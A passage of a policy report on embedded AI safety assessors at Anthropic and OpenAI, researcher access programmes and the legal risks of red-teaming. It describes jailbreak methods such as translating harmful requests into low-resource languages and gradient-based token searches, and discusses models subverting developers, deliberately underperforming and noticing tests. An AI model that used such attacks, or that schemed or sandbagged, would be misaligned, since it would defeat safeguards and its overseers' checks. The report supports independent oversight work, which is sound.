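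The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms much of their account. The reply also conflicts with Amodei's promise, which made no exception for new evaluators. OpenAI's distinction between approving a report and redacting it is fair only if "confidential" is defined narrowly. Another person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. If a contract lets the company redact anything confidential, and nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, the company has something close to a veto over the report.

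For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of nonpublic information with METR. METR wrote each developer a private report, and the developer approved which of its nonpublic facts METR could include in the public report.

### What do the agreements allow?

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15, and they are considerably better than those earlier arrangements. Six METR employees have desks and company hardware at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as its risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't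 see what the embedded team sees.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research lab that evaluates AI models) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside them). The table compares the main terms. A "checkpoint" is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Agreement | What the assessors can see | Contact with staff | Publication |
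|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged material and, as a rule, model architecture | Open, as with a colleague | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Within the review's narrow scope | Anthropic must approve |
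| Anthropic and Faculty | More limited than METR's at first; employee-like access is the aim | Direct conversations planned | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, after redaction |
| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, test results and monitoring records from one large training run | As the assessment requires | Findings, after redaction |
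| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and results, and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | As the assessment requires | Lessons and findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic's three rows reflect its three tiers of evaluators, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access. METR is in the third tier and SecureBio in the first, though Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access after its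 current review. A probation period is reasonable when a company has never worked with an evaluator, but reports by evaluators on probation most need a label saying that Anthropic approved the text.

METR's right to challenge redactions is valuable because it can state publicly that a cut was excessive, even though it can't reveal what Anthropic removed. If METR wrote that a redaction hid evidence against its own reassuring conclusion, readers would know to discount that conclusion. The exclusion of model architecture is a bigger gap, because a design change could affect whether a model's written reasoning still reflects how it reaches an answer. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architecture after internal approval when the stakes justify it, so METR would have to persuade the company case by case.

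In most of these agreements, the assessor chooses the method, but the company has a large say in what the assessor investigates. Under OpenAI's agreement with METR, for example, METR may set its own priorities and design its searches and experiments, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that earns rewards.) METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior, with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive." A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two organizations agreeing on a scope.

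The funding is clearer at Anthropic, which funds Accenture, while METR funds itself. Accounts of OpenAI's agreements with the other three assessors cover access in much more detail than payment. Goodfire's case is the most awkward. The newsletter thezvi compares its assignment to contract work for OpenAI and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests that it values its independence. Even so, its project is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to consulting than to auditing, however useful it is.

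Critics quickly compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks, and about eight more are planned for early 2027. None of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi notes.

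OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, and access to training data and checkpoints is far more than a university group gets. But assessors who can speak only to approved employees, about one topic, for four months do not have employee-like access, so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Anthropic has come much closer to giving METR such access, though not its other evaluators.

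### What may Apollo publish?

Apollo published its terms in unusual detail. Six of its researchers will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

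OpenAI can limit what readers learn at two points, the first being Apollo's access to information. Apollo can examine only the agreed claims, models and time periods, and OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

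Apollo will write two reports for publication, one on training incentives and one on the remaining claims. Each will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Readers might therefore see a clear conclusion with most of the supporting evidence removed, and would have to trust Apollo's opinion of how much the missing evidence matters.

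Apollo has a separate rule for conversations. It cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that the monitoring system was off for nine days in August while agents continued to work. This bears directly on the third claim, because nobody would have noticed an attempt at subversion during those days. Three things could happen:

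1. OpenAI confirms the statement, and Apollo publishes it.
2. OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring logs. It can publish what it found, although OpenAI may ask it to redact the logs themselves.
3. OpenAI declines, and the logs lie outside the agreed period. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how this limits its conclusion.

In the third case, the reader learns that there is a problem with the evidence, but perhaps not that it concerns nine unmonitored days. OpenAI might refuse to confirm this because the engineer was wrong, because confirming it would expose a trade secret, or because it is embarrassing. As Apollo words it, the rule about unfavorable findings applies to redactions, and it's unclear whether it also covers a refusal to confirm. A simple improvement would be to require OpenAI to state which of its permitted reasons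 applies and let Apollo publish that reason.

There is a decent argument for some rule like this, because engineers can be mistaken and a report shouldn't present office rumor as a finding. But an auditor can address that by looking for a second source and describing how strong the evidence is. The company under examination doesn't need to confirm the statement as well.

### Will employees talk to assessors?

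An employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list may also contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list, but this rule gives them no way to report a problem without managers finding out. METR's October 14 proposal called for private staff interviews.

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, which gave its other employees a reason for caution. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI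 safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that colleagues would conclude they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

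OpenAI gave a very different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

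Nobody outside can tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it can't discuss, and the researchers may be honestly describing what managers told them. Either way, the effect on assessments could be bad. An engineer deciding whether to tell Apollo about nine unmonitored days now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute about outside communication, but not what they did wrong. OpenAI could reduce the damage without discussing the three cases by publishing a rule on what employees may tell an embedded assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

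### How much assurance does an audit give?

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much trust an audit deserves, since two audits that reach the same verdict can differ greatly in reliability. The levels run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the proposal is the founding framework of AVERI, an organization launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI.

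The table applies the levels to Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The conclusions are examples of what each level could support.

| Level | Kind of audit | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-limited, with limited access and heavy reliance on what the company supplies | If the company's information is accurate and complete, the auditor saw no attempt in the records it examined |
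| 2 | Deeper access to internal information, with more attention to how the company works | The company's records and practices support the claim, and an honest mistake would probably have come to light |
| 3 | Broader and more sustained, with less need to trust the company | The company would have found it hard to hide a serious attempt |
| 4 | Continuous, and designed to withstand deception | The claim is reliable enough for a rival government to base a treaty on it |

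Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. A level describes how much to trust the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. A dangerous company could receive a damning report at level 3, and a company could advertise a glowing report that reached only level 1.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic has much of what the second level requires. OpenAI's pilots are harder to assign to a level. Apollo may get deeper evidence on its four claims than a typical first-level audit, but OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can interview and can withhold material on several grounds. Apollo therefore can't rule out that it never saw the decisive record. Its reports could help readers by stating a level for each claim, since the evidence about training may be much stronger than the evidence about internal use.

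### Questions that a developer doesn't negotiate

Embedded assessors can find things that nobody could discover by using a company's products. One example is the flaw that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring of agents inside the company. METR also used inside information for a report it published on November 5, in a project separate from the embedded arrangement. From interviews with employees and internal data that Anthropic supplied between mid-August and late October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. An outsider would have struggled to measure this because some of the scores came from unreleased models.

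But outsiders can't check the estimate either. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed figures, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and METR's own team had some disagreements about them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speedup would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason for some secrecy, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgment, which a second team could test only if Anthropic gave it access.

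Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners or negotiate what they may look into, whereas OpenAI chose its four assessors and narrowed METR's proposal. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations, or to provide additional evidence about them. An assessment built around a developer's claims can show that they are false, but it is much less likely to reveal a danger the developer has made no claim about.

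The work announced under OpenAI's four agreements covers alignment, monitoring, safeguards, and chemical and biological weapons. If a psychologist suspects that long conversations with a chatbot make some users' delusions worse, her question falls outside those agreements. If she had to propose the study to the company, it could decline or limit the study to one model and six weeks. Working independently, she could test the public product, publish her method and data, and let another laboratory repeat the study. But she could not learn what only the company's internal records show, including whether its staff already knew about the problem.

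## What access does university safety research need, and what does it get?

A psychologist studying delusions and long chatbot conversations can start with a product sold to the public. A colleague studying what happens inside the model during those conversations can't use that product, because its developer keeps the weights private. Despite these different needs, developers' programs for outside safety researchers mostly offer a discount on the access any customer can buy.

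### Matching the access to the question

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth category to black-box, gray-box and white-box access, called outside-the-box access. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed a model, such as code, training data and internal test results. The table matches five kinds of research with the access each needs.

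| Kind of research | Example question | Minimum access | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral testing | Does the model flatter users who mention their politics? | Automated queries | Log-probabilities and the model's written reasoning |
| Safeguard testing | How often does a harmful request get through? | Automated queries, with permission to send harmful requests | A way to test the model and its filters separately |
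| Interpretability | Does the model keep track of the user's politics internally? | Activations | The ability to change them and watch the effect |
| Studies of training | Which stage of training produced the flattery? | Fine-tuning (further training), or copies of the model from different stages | The training data |
| Studies of real use | How often do people ask the model for political advice? | Statistics on real conversations | The ability to choose which questions the statistics answer |

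Behavioral testing needs the least. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because the results show how a system would behave in practice, whatever its inner workings. Small extras can still make this work much more precise. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a yes-or-no question once in 1,000 tries. A researcher would need about 25,000 queries to estimate that rate with a standard error of a fifth of its value. If the developer revealed log-probabilities, she could read the rate from a single query. (The trick works for one-word answers, but a dangerous paragraph can take too many forms.)

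In safeguard testing, a tester with black-box access can show that a way past the defenses exists, but a failed search proves little. White-box access makes the search far more efficient. Suppose a tester may add 20 tokens to a harmful request and picks each from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about a million ways to change one of those tokens, and a tester with black-box access has to try them one at a time. White-box access lets the tester compute the gradient, which describes how the output would respond to small changes in the input. The tester can use it to roughly rank all million changes at once and try only the best few hundred. Casper and colleagues note that such searches often find gibberish that no person would think to type.

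Black-box testers also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

Casper and colleagues illustrate what interpretability could add with the example of political flattery, where a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. A black-box tester might find no flattery in thousands of conversations but couldn't rule it out in the next one. If a researcher instead trained a classifier to guess each user's politics from the model's activations, and it did no better than chance, the model would seem to have nothing to base the flattery on. This would be stronger evidence, but not proof, because a better classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

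Studies of training suffer most from missing information. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes a researcher who attributed a model's odd behavior to training on human ratings. After publishing, the researcher learned from several credible sources that the model hadn't gone through that training, which undermined the explanation but not the observation itself.

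Bucknall and Trager also examined how researchers accessed the models in 66 safety papers. None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied only on API queries. Company researchers used models that their own organizations had built in 26 of their 37 papers, and academics did so in one of their 18. The search started from the publications of five AI organizations and ended in April 2023, so these shares don't describe the whole field today. Of the 12 researchers they interviewed, seven reported that access was a main factor in which projects they pursued, and all seven were academics.

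### Three levels of access, and the customer below them

Charnock and colleagues built on this work in January 2026 to define three levels of access for outside evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Queries; copies from different stages of training; a "helpful-only" version without training to refuse harmful requests; raw written reasoning; a switch for the safety filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks each word; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning toward a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters |
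| Training data | Excluded topics; hazardous topics included; subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing more | A detailed breakdown, and how the developer selected the data |
| Deployment | The developer's standing instructions to the model; its tools and permissions | Nonpublic details of tools and settings | The design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
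| Safeguards | A list of them, the filters' design and their performance | Nothing more | Filter thresholds, safety training data and rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues regard the first level as the minimum that the EU's code of practice requires, suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. They think developers can clearly provide the second today. The third was still experimental, and as far as they could tell from public information, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. OpenAI has since given one outside company, Goodfire, access to the internal workings of some models through an agreement.

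A university researcher with an ordinary account doesn't reach even level 1. She can't switch off the filters, use a helpful-only version or start testing 20 days before release. Charnock and colleagues classify testing the commercial product as no pre-deployment access. They warn that its guardrails can hide what the model can do, and that query limits can leave too little data for statistically significant results. The basic level for contracted assessors would therefore be a large improvement for most universities.

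### What researchers get in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both give safety researchers API credit, usually worth no more than $1,000. According to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic reviews applications once a month and sometimes receives thousands in a week. It funds work on safety and alignment topics that it considers a high priority. It may reject an application for any reason and doesn't explain rejections. The credit covers only Anthropic's standard models.

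Anthropic's grantees get no exemption from its usage policy, even if their research consists of attacking the model's safeguards. Anthropic suggests that these researchers apply to its bug bounty program, which pays people who find ways around the safeguards. It also suggests that those who already work closely with an Anthropic employee ask that person to seek an internal exemption, but independent critics of the company are the least likely to have such a contact. Some outsiders form these ties through fellowships. One Anthropic program offered 10 to 15 people six months of funding and a mentor from its staff.

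OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credit for research on a wider range of subjects, including fairness and effects on society, and reviews applications every three months. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* restricts the program to people at universities, other research organizations and nonprofits that do research, so unaffiliated researchers don't qualify. Someone who applies in April waits until the June review, then another four to six weeks for the credit. Researchers who move to another university have to apply again.

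OpenAI's publication terms are fairly good. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, which its *Business Terms* make part of the contract, OpenAI welcomes research on the API, and the policy doesn't require researchers to submit papers for approval. OpenAI asks researchers to report safety and security problems immediately, and it may take "appropriate actions", which it doesn't define, to protect users when a publication concerns security or misuse. Still, a university researcher who buys queries has more freedom to publish than Apollo's team has inside OpenAI.

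The companies are more generous to scientists who use their models than to those who examine them. In 2025, Anthropic's AI for Science program offered up to $20,000 in credit, according to the University of British Columbia's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). The program focuses on biology and the life sciences. In July 2026, OpenAI announced free ChatGPT access for 100,000 researchers as part of a $250 million initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes the current offer as three subscriptions for up to a year. Computer scientists qualify, but psychology, law and the social sciences aren't on the list of eligible fields. A chatbot subscription is also poorly suited to experiments that need thousands of automated queries.

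### Studying real conversations

Usage data is harder to get because it belongs to people who never agreed to take part in a study. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes three ways to get it: users donate their own conversations, companies publish statistics, or companies share data directly with researchers.

Developers have begun to try the third route. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude. Researchers write a question for Anthropic's software to answer about every conversation, such as what kind of task the user wants done, and the software returns only aggregate results. METR, one of the three, studied about 250,000 coding conversations, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. The researchers had roughly 60 days to analyze the results,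 and the data excluded business and API customers.

Anthropic could review the studies only for privacy, information that might help people break its usage policies, confidential information and accuracy. The institutions could publish findings inconvenient to the company. Accuracy is the ground most open to abuse, because a company may honestly believe that an unwelcome interpretation is inaccurate. The pilot still let outsiders ask their own questions. According to the post reproduced in The Living Library's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, Anthropic believes the pilot was the first of its kind and hopes to expand it.

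In June, OpenAI (2026) invited research proposals on a narrower subject, the economic effects of AI. Applicants can request usage data, and OpenAI may follow up with those whose proposals match its current research priorities. OpenAI also sets milestones and review processes for the projects it selects. A psychologist studying delusions doesn't fit this program. She could instead ask users to donate their conversations, but the people most at risk may be the least likely to volunteer.

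### A budget for one study

Suppose the psychologist tests one model instead. She scripts 200 conversations of 40 turns each and runs every script five times, because the model's replies vary. In each turn, the simulated user writes 100 tokens and the model writes 400. Her software has to resend the whole conversation with every new turn, so the model reads far more text than it writes. Another model then grades each transcript. The assumed prices are $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written.

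| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text the model reads | 394 million | $1,970 |
| Replies the model writes | 16 million | $400 |
| Transcripts the grading model reads | 20 million | $100 |
| Grades it writes | 0.2 million | $5 |
| Total | | $2,475 |

At these prices, a $1,000 grant pays for about 400 of the 1,000 conversations. Comparing three companies' models would cost about $7,400. The study tests whether long conversations are harmful, and doubling their length would roughly quadruple the largest cost.

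If the developer charged a tenth of the normal price for text its servers had already processed, the total would fall to about $720, and the grant would cover one model but not three. These sums are small for a well-funded laboratory but large for a doctoral student. OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation, enough to fund about 400 of its researcher grants.

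### Models and reasoning that outsiders can't see

More funding wouldn't get researchers access to unreleased models. Anthropic reserves that access for a very limited number of testing partners. OpenAI was more open in December 2024, when it invited safety researchers to apply for early access to several models, including o3-mini. But its *Early Access Terms* (2024) let it withdraw that access without notice, so a student couldn't safely plan a thesis around it. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, argues that the gap between what companies' employees and outsiders can use may grow, and that outside safety researchers should make closing it a priority.

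A developer can also restrict some capabilities of a model that is already on sale. It might reserve advanced hacking features for vetted security teams and sell everyone else a version that refuses requests to use them. A university study of the public version would then measure the refusals. Ordinary customers need that information, but it reveals little about what a vetted user, or someone who stole the weights, could do with the model.

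*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, distinguishes three groups that seek access: governments, outside evaluators and cybersecurity defenders. A university computer scientist might qualify as an evaluator or a defender, but a sociologist who studies how criminals adopt new tools would probably struggle to qualify as either.

Researchers also lose evidence when a model's reasoning is hidden. If a model answers a biology question badly, its written reasoning may show whether it couldn't answer correctly or deliberately underperformed. Apollo and OpenAI also used such reasoning to count how often models wrote that someone might be testing them, which a university team can't do if it sees only final answers.

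Developers have a commercial reason to hide the reasoning, because a competitor could train its own model on it. OpenAI's early-access terms banned this use of its models' output. Casper and colleagues also cite evidence that models' explanations often don't match how they reached an answer, so researchers shouldn't treat the reasoning as a reliable record. It is still useful evidence, which is presumably why Charnock and colleagues include it in their lowest access level.

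### When the model changes or disappears

Suppose a laboratory reports in March that a chatbot encouraged a delusion in 12% of test conversations. In May, another laboratory runs the same test and gets 5%. Outsiders often can't tell whether the first study was wrong or the developer had since updated the model, rewritten its standing instructions or added a filter.

Researchers have long complained about poor information on model versions. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers and found that most didn't provide enough stability or explain their versions, including changes to filters, clearly enough. Researchers can protect themselves to some extent by recording the exact version and date, and by running a small set of fixed prompts at the start and end of a study. If the answers shift by more than chance would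 explain, something has changed, but the researchers won't know what.

Retiring a model is worse, because nobody outside the company can then repeat the experiment. If the developer disputes the 12% figure a year later, testing its newest model won't settle the argument. In special cases, Anthropic gives researchers access to certain retired models at the standard price, through a form separate from its credit program. This is sensible, but Anthropic still decides which old findings about its models outsiders may recheck.

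Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers keep older models available to researchers after releasing newer ones. This is among the easiest of researchers' requests to justify, since it reveals nothing that customers couldn't already see when the model was on sale. Keeping every old model available at full speed would tie up expensive hardware, but a slow service that runs only on request might be enough for replication.

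### Can open-weight models take their place?

With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can do almost everything in the first table except study its training data or its real users. They can read activations, fine-tune the model and switch off its safeguards without the developer's permission. No company can change or retire their copy, so another laboratory can repeat the experiment years later.

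Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier, and this gap in capability is the usual objection to using them for research. The gap is short by academic standards, since a university might take a year to fund, run and publish a study of the best closed model, and open-weight models will probably have overtaken that model before the paper appears. The gap matters much more for urgent questions, such as whether a model released last week can help an amateur make a weapon.

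Running the largest open-weight models is expensive, too. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that fine-tuning them was too expensive and complex for a project. Universities would need more computing power to rely on these models, and getting it depends mainly on public funding.

The more serious limitation is that findings from open-weight models may not carry over to commercial chatbots. Some do; Casper and colleagues report that researchers used open models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. But an open-weight model doesn't include the filters, standing instructions and account monitoring that surround a commercial chatbot, so anyone who wants to know whether ChatGPT's safeguards protect a suicidal teenager has to test ChatGPT itself.

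Open-weight models work well in place of closed ones for studying how language models work in general, but they are poorly suited to checking a company's claims about its own product. The best studies will often use both kinds of model, developing a hypothesis on an open model and then testing it with ordinary queries to a closed one.

### How could developers share more safely?

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Gradients and activations could help someone reconstruct parts of a model, and criminals could use a helpful-only version as easily as researchers could. Checking applicants' identities, supervising them and protecting the data all take staff time. The large number of applications Anthropic has received suggests that this work is substantial even for a program that offers only credit.

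Casper and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the security risk. A developer could let researchers run white-box experiments on its servers without allowing them to copy the weights. In one version, the researcher gets a mock model and mock data to write the experiment with, then submits it for the developer to run on the real ones. For deeper access, researchers could work in a secure room at the company, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear facilities.

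None of these methods fully solves the problem. Some combinations of harmless-looking results can reveal the weights, so Casper and colleagues think someone would have to rule on disputed requests. They consider it an open research problem to design a system that is both secure and flexible. Charnock and colleagues found that encryption tools that protect both sides' secrets were still too slow for large computations and too cumbersome to use reliably at scale. A secure room is practical for six assessors on a four-month contract, but much less so for a student in another country who needs to rerun an analysis outside office hours.

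Security experts don't treat these risks as a reason to keep researchers out. RUSI (2026) studied secure access for evaluation companies and independent researchers. According to a summary by Smart Thinking (2026), it recommended that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations and that everyone use the same terms for levels of access. Casper and colleagues add that auditors might be less of a leak risk than employees, because AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers.

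Developers could start by providing clear version names, notice of changes and access to retired models, which are cheap and carry little risk. These measures would help every behavioral study and wouldn't require a secure room. Log-probabilities and raw reasoning expose more, so it makes sense to limit them to vetted researchers. White-box access to the newest models will probably remain rare for some time, and should go first to studies that can't be done with open-weight models.

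Even with better security, someone would still have to decide which researchers get access. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that developers who choose the researchers can favor projects that match their own priorities or threaten their business less. They propose that an independent body run the access program instead. A developer could still object that an experiment would leak its secrets, but it couldn't reject one because it expected to dislike the result.

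## Which contract terms and laws put independent researchers at risk?

Researchers who need no special access to a model can still get into trouble for how they use the access they have. Suppose a university team tests whether a chatbot's safeguards, which work fairly well in English, also work in Hausa, Khmer and seven other languages that are less common online. The team writes 300 harmful requests in English, translates them into the other nine languages, and sends every version, including the English one, four times, for a total of 12,000 prompts.

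In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with 79% of the requests in at least one of those languages, compared with less than 1% in English. A study like this requires no stolen files or inside help, but researchers can only test a safeguard by trying to get past it, which developers' terms generally prohibit.

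### What did the team agree to?

The first risk comes from the account agreement, which a research team accepts before sending any prompts. From early 2024, users agreed under OpenAI's consumer terms not to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations," extract output automatically, or use output to develop competing models. By 2025, Anthropic's usage policy banned jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) without the company's prior authorization. Google's rules for generative AI also prohibited getting around safety filters, but allowed for exceptions on scientific grounds.

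The ban on bypassing safeguards covers the whole study. The ban on automatic extraction matters if the team tests the chatbot's website, which may have filters that the API lacks. Obeying it by typing one prompt a minute would take 200 hours. The ban on competing models could matter if the team uses the chatbot's answers to train a small program that recognizes harmful ones. Developers offer moderation tools too, so a cautious university lawyer might want the company's agreement in writing, even though few people would call such a program a rival to ChatGPT. Developers revise these terms often, so the team should save a copy of the version in force on the day it starts.

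Permission to attack a model's safeguards is hard to get, even for researchers who receive free credit from Anthropic. OpenAI's rules on publication are fairly generous, but they do not permit such attacks.

Breaking the terms is a breach of contract, which is not in itself a crime. A developer that sued would normally have to show a loss, which would be hard when the team had paid for its 12,000 prompts. Suspending the account is much easier because the developer doesn't have to go to court.

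*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

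Researchers often had no clear way to appeal. Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies and found evidence of an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Some companies promised not to punish good-faith research, but mostly research on conventional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, but exactly what the promise covered remained unclear.

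If the developer suspends the language team's account after 7,200 prompts, the team has results for six languages and none for the other four. Any other project that uses the same account also stops.

### When is a prompt a computer crime?

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It covers people who access a computer without authorization and people who exceed their authorized access to obtain information. Prosecutors can bring charges, and the computer's owner can sue, usually only if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year. The owner might count its engineers' time toward that sum. At $150 an hour, 40 hours spent investigating unusual traffic in Hausa would cost $6,000.

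For years, courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms of service was enough to violate the CFAA. The researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) were in nearly the same position as the language team. They wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers, which the sites' terms prohibited, and asked a federal court in Washington to rule that prosecutors couldn't charge them for it. The judge concluded that breaking a public website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, but other courts don't have to follow a district judge's conclusion. He then dismissed the case as moot because the researchers no longer had a prosecution to fear, and did not decide whether the First Amendment protected them.

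The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held, 6–3, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access by getting information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The Court compared the question to whether a gate is up or down, but a footnote left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

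The language team has a paid account, so it is authorized to use the chatbot. If it asks in Hausa how to make a bomb and the chatbot explains, the team has broken the developer's rules without opening anyone's files. A prompt that makes the chatbot reveal its hidden standing instructions is harder to defend, because those instructions resemble a file the developer meant to keep private. Longpre and colleagues note that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complicated, and *Van Buren*, which was about a database, does not resolve it.

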